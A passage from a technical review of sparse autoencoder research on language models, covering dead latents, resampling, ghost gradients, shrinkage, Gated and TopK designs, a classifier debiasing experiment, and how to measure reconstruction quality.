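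The Pythia group had suggested that its scores fell with depth because GPT-4 never saw which tokens a latent promotes. That can't be the reason here, since these raters did see those tokens. Later latents may really be less clean, but Kissane and colleagues also found that latents in the middle layers were more abstract, and expected raters to miss some abstract patterns.

The rise in residual-stream L0 is harder to interpret. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient in every layer, although activations grow with depth. If activations double, the squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the penalty matters less and more latents can fire. Marks objected that Bloom's code divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, which would make the penalty matter more in later layers. Another reader quoted a line of code that divides by the square root of the variance instead.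 If training used that line, both terms double and the growth in activations doesn't explain the rise in L0. In that case, more information may be active in the later layers, but only a run that varied the penalty could confirm it. The flat L0 in the attention dictionaries doesn't help settle the question, because the researchers aimed for an L0 of about 20.

### Removing a gender signal from a classifier

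Agreement on L0 and live latents doesn't make a dictionary useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who included Bloom, Marks, Conmy and Nanda, wrote in *SAEBench* that most earlier evaluations had relied on proxy measures of unclear practical relevance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a practical test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained new dictionaries for Pythia-70M's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and released them with the paper. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on about 2 billion tokens.

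Their method finds the latents that matter most for a given behaviour. Let $m$ be a measure of the model's performance, such as the error on the right answer. For each latent, they estimate how much $m$ would change if the latent's activation $f_j$ were zero:

$$\Delta m \approx -f_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}$$

This takes one pass through the model for all latents, whereas deleting them one by one would take thousands. In practice, they used a more accurate version that averages the slope at ten points between zero and $f_j$. They call the latents with the largest effects, and the connections between them, a sparse feature circuit. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance at choosing the right verb form after a singular or plural subject, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

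For the practical test, Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell whether a short professional biography described a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could learn to predict the labels from either profession or gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

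The researchers found 67 latents that mattered to the classifier, inspected each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these 55 responded to pronouns or names. The researchers set the 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
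| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy near 50% means the classifier's answers no longer reveal the person's gender. The classifier with latents removed almost matched one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues chose the latents without using balanced labels. They could not repeat the procedure with neurons because hardly any were readable enough to judge. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick neurons, an advantage the latent method did not have, and the results were still much worse.

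In the same paper, outside volunteers from an online group of machine learning researchers gave random latents an average score of 53 out of 100 and random neurons 33. The latents in the gender experiment averaged 82. Random latents scored higher than neurons, as in Anthropic's ratings, but the gap of 20 points out of 100 is far smaller than Anthropic's 12 out of 14.

A 2025 post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, later showed that the task was too easy. (SHIFT is the method for removing latents.) Ten of the 55 latents come from the embedding, the model's first step, where each token has a fixed vector regardless of context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. A dictionary that only recognised individual words would have been enough for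 most of the result.

Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training text, without a dictionary, worked about as well as the full method. A classifier trained on that text and reading an earlier layer scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group. A classifier reading the layer that Marks and colleagues used scored 86.5%.

The gender experiment therefore shows that people could interpret these latents well enough to choose the right ones, and that removing them had the intended effect. It doesn't show that the dictionary offered anything a list of words could not. A commenter who accepted this criticism pointed out that deleting words only works if someone already knows which signal to remove, whereas reading through latents might reveal one nobody had suspected.

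## Controlled comparisons of training choices and dead latents

The dictionaries released for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small ranged from almost no dead latents to more than 80% dead. They usually differed in several settings at once, so comparing them doesn't reveal which setting caused the difference. Bricken and colleagues had not rigorously tested the parts of their own recipe one at a time either. Most of the useful comparisons came later, between December 2023 and mid-2024.

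### How a latent dies

A latent fires when its input $z_j = \mathbf{w}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_j$ is positive. While it is firing, the training cost changes with its activation at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{cost}}{\partial f_j} = \lambda - 2\,\mathbf{d}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

The dot product measures how much of the remaining reconstruction error lies along the latent's dictionary direction. Training strengthens the latent on a token if that amount exceeds $\lambda/2$ and weakens it otherwise. A latent that points in a useless direction therefore gets weaker nearly every time it fires, until it stops firing.

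Once a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every training example, the latent gets no gradient. The gradients for its encoder weights and bias are proportional to the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, and the gradient for its dictionary direction is proportional to $f_j$, which is also zero. The latent's own parameters therefore stop changing, apart from the effect of leftover momentum in the optimiser. The shared bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ still moves and could revive the latent by accident, but no term in the loss favours this.

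Bricken and colleagues report that more latents seemed to die when the learning rate was high, batches were small, training ran for too many steps, data was repeated, or too many tokens came from the same passage. The choice of optimiser also mattered. They give no figures for any of these effects.

### Anthropic's resampling procedure

Resampling gives dead latents a new start. In the October 2023 runs, it had six steps:

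1. Every 25,000 steps, up to step 100,000, find each latent that has stayed silent for the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be picked.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input, scale it to length one, and use it as the latent's new dictionary direction.
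5. Point the encoder vector the same way, but make it only a fifth as long as the average encoder vector among live latents. Set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's running averages for every parameter that has changed.

The short encoder vector limits the disruption to latents that already work. Each reset still caused a sudden rise in the loss, and resetting too often made training diverge. All four resets happened in the first tenth of a million-step run, which left the reset latents plenty of time to learn.

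Bricken and colleagues give no figures for the procedure's advantage over random re-initialisation, or over no resampling at all.

### Conmy's ranking on the one-layer GELU model

In December 2023, Arthur Conmy tested several of these training choices on gelu-1l, the model Nanda had used. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks five of them by their effect on L0 and loss recovered.

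Conmy first chose the dictionary width, relying mainly on Anthropic's own plots. He thought a dictionary that recovered only 79% of the loss, as A/1 did, was too poor a basis for interpretation. His runs used about 65,000 and 131,000 latents, or 32 and 64 per neuron. *Feature Hedging* (2025) later gave another reason to avoid narrow dictionaries. Their latents mix features that tend to occur together, and the mixing gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

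The second training choice was resampling. In almost all of Conmy's runs, loss recovered jumped when latents were reset at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. L0 also jumped, but soon fell back to slightly above its earlier level. He then compared a version of Anthropic's procedure with ordinary random re-initialisation on several dictionaries of 131,000 latents. Random re-initialisation gave slightly lower L0 but much lower loss recovered. This is the most direct support for the idea that Nanda's random resets harmed his dictionary, because Conmy and Nanda used the same language model.

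The third was a learning-rate change that Anthropic had not used. At the start of training and after every reset, Conmy cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value, then raised it back over 1,000 steps. This improved loss recovered moderately, but less than Anthropic's resampling did.

The learning rate itself came fourth. Lower rates produced fewer dead latents early on, but those runs seemed likely to end with a higher L0 and no better reconstruction, so Conmy chose 0.0012. Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that lower rates gave a lower loss and more good latents if training ran long enough. Conmy had stopped his low-rate runs early, so the two results may not conflict.

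These results are all preliminary, as Conmy said. Most runs trained on about 245 million vectors (60,000 steps of 4,096), compared with Anthropic's 8 billion. He didn't measure how interpretable the latents were.

### Whether shuffling matters

Anthropic advised drawing every batch from many different texts. Conmy normally shuffled a buffer of about 524,000 vectors and expected training to get much worse without shuffling. Instead, three unshuffled runs did better than his best shuffled ones. He still did not recommend that anyone stop shuffling.

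A later experiment helps explain this result. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling was important on Pythia-2.8B. They used passages of 2,048 tokens, whereas Conmy's earlier passages were 128 tokens long. An unshuffled batch of 4,096 vectors would cover 32 of the short passages but only two of the long ones, which is a very narrow sample of text. The two experiments also used different models, so passage length may not account for the difference, but the arithmetic is a reason to follow Anthropic's advice when passages are long.

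### Ghost gradients

Resampling became less effective as dictionaries grew. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could die despite resampling. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed an alternative called ghost grads, which gives dead latents an artificial gradient.

The method treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for two million tokens. On each training step, it runs the dead latents through a second pass that replaces the ReLU with an exponential (the part Bloom's code had got wrong). An input of −3 then gives about 0.05 instead of zero. The exponential always has a positive slope, so the latent can learn again.

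The method then scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the residual, the part of the activation vector that the live latents did not reconstruct. It computes the squared error between the scaled output and the residual, rescales that error to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the training loss. Because the scaled output is too short, training tends to increase the dead latents' inputs, which pushes them towards firing.

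Ghost grads left very few dead latents, and often none. Dictionaries trained this way did as well as or better than those trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute needed to train the autoencoder, but that could still be less than the compute needed to train a huge dictionary in which most latents die.

In February Anthropic reported that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. Tom Conerly had also found a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. One possible reason is that the rescaling fixes the total size of the correction, so each dead latent receives a much larger share when only a few are marked dead than when all of them are. In March Anthropic withdrew its recommendation of ghost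 grads because other changes and bug fixes had improved training so much that they no longer gave a meaningful gain.

By April, Anthropic had a recipe that left less than 1% of latents dead without ghost grads or resampling. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction it writes. The L1 coefficient rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to develop useful directions before the full penalty applies. Dictionary directions can have any length, but the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, so lengthening a direction no longer lowers the penalty. The team considered this last change the most important, though they had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

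On a one-layer model, the recipe produced dictionaries of 131,072 latents that recovered 96.4% of the loss with an L0 of 39, or 91.4% with an L0 of 20. Training each dictionary took about 800 million activation vectors, a tenth as many as the 2023 runs used. The many dead latents in early reproductions therefore came largely from how people trained autoencoders at the time, at least on small models.

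Conerly and his co-authors report that, in some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. In most comparisons of this kind, a modest difference in L0 between two recipes may therefore mean little.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts latents that survive. Take a single latent whose dictionary direction has length one, and suppose a feature is present with strength $x$ along that direction. If the latent's activation is $f$, the cost is

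$$(x-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

$$-2(x-f)+\lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $x = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best activation is 1.75. The squared error is 0.0625 and the penalty is 0.875, for a total loss of 0.9375, while the accurate activation of 2 gives a loss of 1. Researchers call this reduction shrinkage or feature suppression. Every activation shrinks by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share. A feature of strength 0.5 would lose half its activation, and one below 0.25 would never activate the latent.

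The amount of shrinkage depends on how the code measures squared error. Many implementations average it over the $n$ dimensions of the activation vector instead of adding it up. The cost for one latent then becomes

$$\frac{(x-f)^2}{n} + \lambda f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = x - \frac{n\lambda}{2}$$

With 512 dimensions and the same $\lambda$ of 0.5, the formula subtracts 128, and the latent would never fire. A coefficient of about 0.001 would give 1.75 again. An L1 coefficient copied from someone else's code can therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands, which is enough to kill nearly every latent or leave the dictionary hardly sparse.

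Wright and Sharkey derived the averaged version and measured shrinkage on Pythia-70M in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). The table lists their coefficient and three others, all converted to the scale they would have if the squared error were a sum.

| | Coefficient in the code | Squared error | Dimensions | Equivalent for summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/1 and related runs | 0.004 | averaged | 512 | 2 |
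| Conmy | 0.008 to 0.016 | averaged | 2,048 | 16 to 33 |
| Wright and Sharkey | 0.002 | averaged | 512 | 1 |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 5 | summed | any | 5 |

After conversion, Wright and Sharkey's coefficient and Anthropic's later one differ by a factor of about five, although Wright and Sharkey's is 2,500 times smaller before conversion. Even the converted numbers aren't fully comparable, because a penalty that takes 1 off each activation matters less in a model whose activations are large. Anthropic's April recipe corrects for this by rescaling the data so that vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. In some of their runs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead divided the squared error by the average length of the vectors.

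### Removing the penalty after training

Wright and Sharkey trained a dictionary of 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors.

To fix this, they trained the dictionary normally, then continued for a while without the penalty. In this second stage, they added a multiplier for each latent and trained the multipliers with the decoder. The encoder had to stay fixed, because versions that trained any part of it quickly lost their sparsity. With the encoder fixed, each latent still fires on exactly the same tokens as before.

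This reduced the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the extra perplexity caused by running Pythia on reconstructions. Adjusting only the multipliers and the decoder's bias removed 16%. Most of the damage therefore had some other cause or was a form of shrinkage that rescaling could not undo.

The single-latent formula also only partly predicted which latents would shrink. Weaker latents needed larger multipliers, as it predicts. But it also implies that firing frequency should not matter, and in layer 5 the correlation between the multiplier and the logarithm of firing frequency was 0.79. The method did not revive dead latents either, of which there were 422 in the third layer and only six in the last.

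Anthropic had tried a penalty based on the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for strong activations and so stops pushing them down. Dictionaries trained with it recovered more of the loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Some fired on more than 10% of tokens, and the team could not eliminate them. The standard measurements improved while the dictionaries became less useful, so those measurements can't show whether any other remedy works.

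### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, traced shrinkage to the encoder's two jobs. It decides which latents are active and also estimates how strong they are, but only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated autoencoder separates the two:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}$$

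$$f_j = \begin{cases}\text{ReLU}(z_{\text{mag},j}) & \text{if } z_{\text{gate},j} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two matrices share their directions, and each latent has only an extra scaling factor and bias. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of $\mathbf{z}_{\text{gate}}$. The on-off decision has no useful gradient, so another loss term penalizes the error in reconstructing the input from those same positive parts through a frozen copy of the decoder. This trains the gate to open for latents that help reconstruct the input.

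With shared directions, the whole encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero below a threshold and the full value above it. An ordinary ReLU outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold. For example, if inputs scatter around 0 from interference when a feature is absent and are around 2 when it is present, a threshold of 1 removes most of the interference with either function. But when the feature's true strength is 2, the ReLU outputs 1, while the JumpReLU outputs 2.

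The researchers compared the two designs on gelu-1l's neurons, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B, a larger model from Google. Gated autoencoders take up to 50% more computation to train, so the researchers gave the ordinary ones 50% more latents. On gelu-1l, Gated autoencoders reconstructed better at every level of sparsity and showed almost no shrinkage. The next table gives pairs of runs on Pythia-2.8B that recovered nearly the same share of the loss. In the shrinkage column, 1 means reconstructions have the right size overall.

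| Site in Pythia-2.8B | Autoencoder | Loss recovered | L0 | Shrinkage | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 4 | ordinary | 91.0% | 62 | 0.93 | 97% |
| | Gated | 90.9% | 25 | 1.01 | 91% |
| MLP, layer 12 | ordinary | 82.0% | 78 | 0.93 | 99.6% |
| | Gated | 81.3% | 35 | 1.01 | 98% |
| Attention, layer 28 | ordinary | 73.3% | 92 | 0.82 | 71% |
| | Gated | 73.4% | 28 | 0.99 | 68% |

The Gated versions needed less than half as many active latents in each case. Part of this difference could be superficial, since an ordinary autoencoder has many very weak activations that raise L0 but contribute little. The researchers acknowledge that pruning that takes little compute might reduce the difference.

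Fixing shrinkage explains only a little of the Gated autoencoder's improvement over an ordinary one. On gelu-1l, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder. They concluded that the Gated design also learns better directions.

They then checked whether interpretability had declined, as it had with Anthropic's penalty. Raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as interpretable, uninterpretable or in between, without knowing which kind of autoencoder each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The difference could be due to chance, but a large loss of interpretability is unlikely.

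### Dead latents that followed no clear rule

The Gated design did not solve the problem of dead latents, as the table's last column shows. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used resampling throughout and still found latent death unpredictable. Several of their published runs differ in only one setting, and the results contradict some common advice.

On Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20, raising the learning rate from 0.00075 to 0.001 cut the share of live latents from 36% to 3%, as Anthropic's experience would suggest. At layer 13, with a different L1 coefficient, the same increase raised the share from 26% to 65%.

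The effect of the L1 penalty was also unexpected. In one MLP layer of Pythia-2.8B, lowering the coefficient from 0.000035 to 0.000007 reduced the share of live latents from 96% to 17%. If the penalty were the main cause of dead latents, weakening it should have left more of them alive. The Pythia group had also seen many latents die in MLP layers with no penalty. Under a weak penalty, a minority of latents may fire so often that they leave little error for the others to reduce. L0 in that layer rose from 21 to 269 as the live share fell, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody tested it directly.

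### TopK autoencoders

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the L1 penalty altogether. Their encoder computes every latent's input, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big)$$

If the inputs to four latents are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4 and $k$ is 2, the activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the activations that remain. The researcher also sets L0 directly instead of searching for a coefficient that produces it, so there are no coefficients to compare across codebases. The disadvantage is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is.

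The OpenAI team compared TopK autoencoders with ordinary ReLU and Gated ones on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated. With 131,072 latents, TopK did better than both when the team ran the language model on the reconstructions.

They also used a different method to retest whether shrinkage was the main problem. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the activations that minimised reconstruction error. For ReLU autoencoders, these activations were usually larger than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, which agrees with the Gated result on a different model.

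TopK does not prevent dead latents either. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of latents died, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which Anthropic's April recipe did independently, reduced this share. So did adding an auxiliary loss, which serves the same purpose as ghost gradients and trains the dead latents with the largest inputs to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

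With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in the team's largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. The paper's earlier version, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), reports that the auxiliary loss removed almost all dead latents by the end of training. The ReLU autoencoders in the comparison also had few dead latents, no more than the TopK ones, so dead latents can't explain why TopK reconstructed better.

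### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 combines several of these ideas. It uses a JumpReLU with a separate learned threshold for each latent. To help keep latents alive from the start, it sets the initial biases so that each of the $m$ latents fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the data, which makes about 10,000 active on every vector. The sparsity coefficient then rises from zero over all of training, not just the first 5%.

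The recipe also adds a very small penalty for latents that do not fire, which the team found extremely helpful. The penalty grows with a latent's distance below its threshold, so an inactive latent always gets a slight push back towards firing. This addresses a problem in ReLU autoencoders, where dead latents receive no gradient and so cannot recover.

This recipe brings back the hyperbolic tangent penalty that Anthropic had set aside in 2024. The researchers did not say whether JumpReLU solved the earlier problem of latents firing too often, and they had not tested most of their choices separately.

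*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that newer sparse autoencoder designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity, but that none is clearly superior on practical tasks. Some improvements also have drawbacks. Matryoshka autoencoders, a recent design, require small nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. According to *Feature Hedging*, these small portions mix features that occur together, the usual fault of narrow dictionaries, although adjusting the weight on each portion helps.

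Dead latents also persist in some autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features. It includes BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch but lets the number vary by token. At an L0 of 15, dead latents increased in BatchTopK autoencoders and especially in Matryoshka ones, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. The latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, much like the ultralow-density latents of 2023. A version of the auxiliary loss designed for Matryoshka autoencoders reduced the number of dead latents and improved the dictionaries.

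## How much of the model survives reconstruction

Researchers judged most of the training choices above by L0 and loss recovered. Loss recovered comes from a splicing test, which compares the damage from putting the autoencoder's output in place of the activations with the damage from putting zeros there:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

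For A/1 the fraction is 0.21, so the dictionary recovers 79%.

### Figures on different scales

The table collects the results for the dictionaries in the earlier sections, with L0 where it is known.

| Dictionary | Site | Latents | L0 | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/1 | MLP activations, one-layer model | 4,096 | – | 79% recovered | zeros |
| A/5 | MLP activations, one-layer model | 131,072 | – | 94.5% recovered | zeros |
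| Nanda | MLP activations, gelu-1l | 16,384 | – | 92% recovered | zeros |
| Cunningham and colleagues | residual stream, Pythia-70M, layer 2 | – | – | perplexity rises from 25 to 40 | none |
| Marks and Mueller, smaller set | MLP outputs, Pythia-70M, all layers | 8,192 | 10–235 | 87–98% recovered | not stated in their post |
| Marks and Mueller, larger set | MLP outputs, Pythia-70M, all layers | 32,768 | 3–44 | 72–95% recovered | not stated in their post |
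| Bloom | residual stream, GPT-2 small, all layers | 24,576 | 12–71 | loss rises from 3.3 to 3.32–3.57 | none |

It would be a mistake to rank the dictionaries by this table, because the results are in different units and most of the conversions need information that is missing. One conversion is easy. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the Pythia result corresponds to a rise of

$$\ln 40 - \ln 25 = \ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$$

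nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). Bloom's worst layer adds about 0.27 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.3. For Bloom's first two layers the rise is only 0.02 or 0.03, less than the rounding error in an intact loss of "3.3".

Converting these rises to percentages requires the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros, which depends heavily on the site. Zeroing one MLP removes a single contribution to the residual stream, while zeroing the stream itself removes everything the model has computed so far. If zeroing the stream left Pythia guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens, its loss would be $\ln 50{,}000$, or 10.8, and the rise of 0.47 nats would count as 94% recovered, almost the same as A/5. If the same rise came from replacing the output of an MLP whose removal added only 0.5 nats, the score would be 6%.

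A rise of a few tenths of a nat is substantial. One reader of Bloom's post objected that 0.3 nats is roughly the gap in loss on the Pile between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, a model nearly seven times as large. That rise comes from inserting one autoencoder, and reading the whole model through dictionaries would require inserting twelve. Bloom had raised a similar worry in the post, comparing a dictionary to a DNA sequencer whose output is too unreliable to put back into the bacteria.

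Differences in L0 make comparison harder still, since a dictionary can always recover more by using more latents per token. The high scores in the later layers of Marks and Mueller's smaller set depended partly on a group of latents that fired very often. Without an L0 for A/1 or Nanda's dictionary, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 79% and 92% comes from a better dictionary and how much from a less sparse one.

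The comparison between A/1 and A/5 is cleaner, because Bricken and colleagues trained both on the same model with the same L1 coefficient. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide cut the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%, so each doubling removed, on average, a little under a quarter of what was left. They expected this pattern because they thought the model had a long tail of features, so that each further improvement in loss would require more features than the last.

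### Zeros are an easy baseline

Even when two studies both use zeroed activations as the baseline, that baseline inflates their percentages. A neuron's average activation is rarely zero, and the rest of the model has learned to work with typical values. Setting every neuron to zero therefore removes the MLP's information about the current token and also shifts the residual stream by an amount that never occurred in training.

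Mean ablation avoids the second problem by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over many tokens. This carries no information about the current token, yet Nanda found that it recovered 25% of the loss on gelu-1l. On a scale that starts from mean ablation, Nanda's dictionary scores

$$\frac{92 - 25}{100 - 25} \approx 89\%$$

The correction is small here because the dictionary scored close to the top of the scale, and it would be larger for a weaker dictionary. If mean ablation also recovered 25% in Anthropic's model, which nobody has reported, A/1's score would drop from 79% to 72%.

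Bricken and colleagues similarly warned in their appendix that removing the MLP "may be an especially bad baseline" and that the percentage is therefore an overestimate. In informal experiments, they got similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. This is a more serious problem than the choice between zeros and averages. If a much smaller MLP can supply most of the benefit, a reconstruction could score 90% and still miss nearly everything that the extra neurons do.

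Loss recovered also doesn't measure whether people understand the latents, because the splicing test uses their exact activations. A stricter test would replace those with activations that a language model predicts from the written explanations. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a straightforward version of this test, with 100,000 latents, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens.

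### Reconstructions compared with random errors

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If that probability is 20% both before and after the swap, the loss is the same, even if the most probable wrong token has changed from "river" to "bank". In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested reconstructions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which takes into account changes in every token's probability.

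Gurnee used Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens. The question was whether a reconstruction does more harm than an arbitrary error of the same size. For each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, Gurnee drew a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length one and formed

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{random}} = \mathbf{x} + \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert\,\mathbf{u}$$

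This vector is exactly as far from the original as the reconstruction is. An error in a random direction should mostly miss the directions that matter for the model's output. One might expect a good dictionary's errors to miss them at least as well, since the dictionary is supposed to capture those directions and drop only the rest.

The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution across tokens shifted, so a few extreme tokens can't account for the averages. The gap varied widely between tokens, though, with many reconstructions doing about as much harm as a random error and many others doing far more.

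Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, but shortening the original vectors by the same amount barely affected the predictions, and restoring the reconstructions to full length did not help. The second explanation was that errors at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up, whereas random errors cancel. But when Gurnee replaced the vector at only one token per passage, the reconstruction still damaged the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random error did.

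For the attention dictionaries on GPT-2 small, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. This is less surprising given that an attention layer adds one contribution to the residual stream, while a residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct the sum of everything added before it.

Gurnee suggested several possible explanations but was not sure of any. Some features might be active on most tokens, in which case the L1 penalty makes the dictionary less likely to represent them. For example, GPT-2's information about position takes up around 20 dimensions and is present at every token. Other features might not be directions, or the dictionaries might have needed more training.

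The remaining suggestion was that random directions are a poor comparison. Activations do not spread evenly through the 768 dimensions of the stream, and the model may mostly ignore some of those dimensions. Suppose it responds to only a fraction $p$ of them. Then only a share $p$ of a random error's squared length lies in the dimensions that affect the output. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so a reconstruction error lying wholly within those dimensions would increase the divergence $1/p$ times as much as a random error of the same length. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require $p$ to be between 45% and 22%, which is not implausible.

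### A fairer comparison

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this last suggestion. They kept the size of the error but took its direction from the difference between two vectors unrelated to the activation they were changing, so that it pointed along a direction in which activations vary. The two vectors were either real activations or random vectors with the same average and correlations between dimensions as real activations.

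Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed Gurnee's result with purely random directions. With the new directions, the damage was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, and in layer 6 the two were nearly equal for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. The match was worse in some other layers, and they did not explain why.

An earlier attempt at the same correction had pushed each activation $\mathbf{x}$ towards another activation $\mathbf{y}$. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this was unfair in the opposite direction, because adding a multiple of $\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{x}$ partly erases $\mathbf{x}$, which damages predictions more than adding something unrelated.

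The gap Gurnee found therefore came mostly from the baseline. The result is still disappointing for the dictionaries. Their errors do about as much harm as a typical disturbance of the same size along directions the model uses, so training has not pushed the errors towards directions the model ignores. Nothing in the training loss would do so, because squared error treats all directions alike.

Dictionaries also seem to miss something about how latents combine. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of latents. A real activation is surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes barely affect the output. The artificial activations had no such plateau, even when the researchers matched some of the statistical and geometric properties of real combinations. Combining latents at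 plausible strengths is evidently not enough to produce an activation that GPT-2 processes like a real one.

### What the missing part contains

For OpenAI's TopK autoencoders, the best fit to squared error against dictionary width included a constant term, which no increase in width would remove. This suggests that the errors did not come only from features that the dictionary was too small to include.

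Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors directly. Smith had also worked on the Pythia dictionaries, but this study used larger models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with dictionaries that other groups had released. The researchers collected about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

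$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\mathbf{x} + \text{remainder}$$

A simple case shows why such a map might work. Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}$, and that direction is at right angles to every other feature. The feature's strength on any token is $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, so the reconstruction is missing $(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$, which is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$. A linear map should therefore be able to predict most of the error from missing features, but it may not predict other errors.

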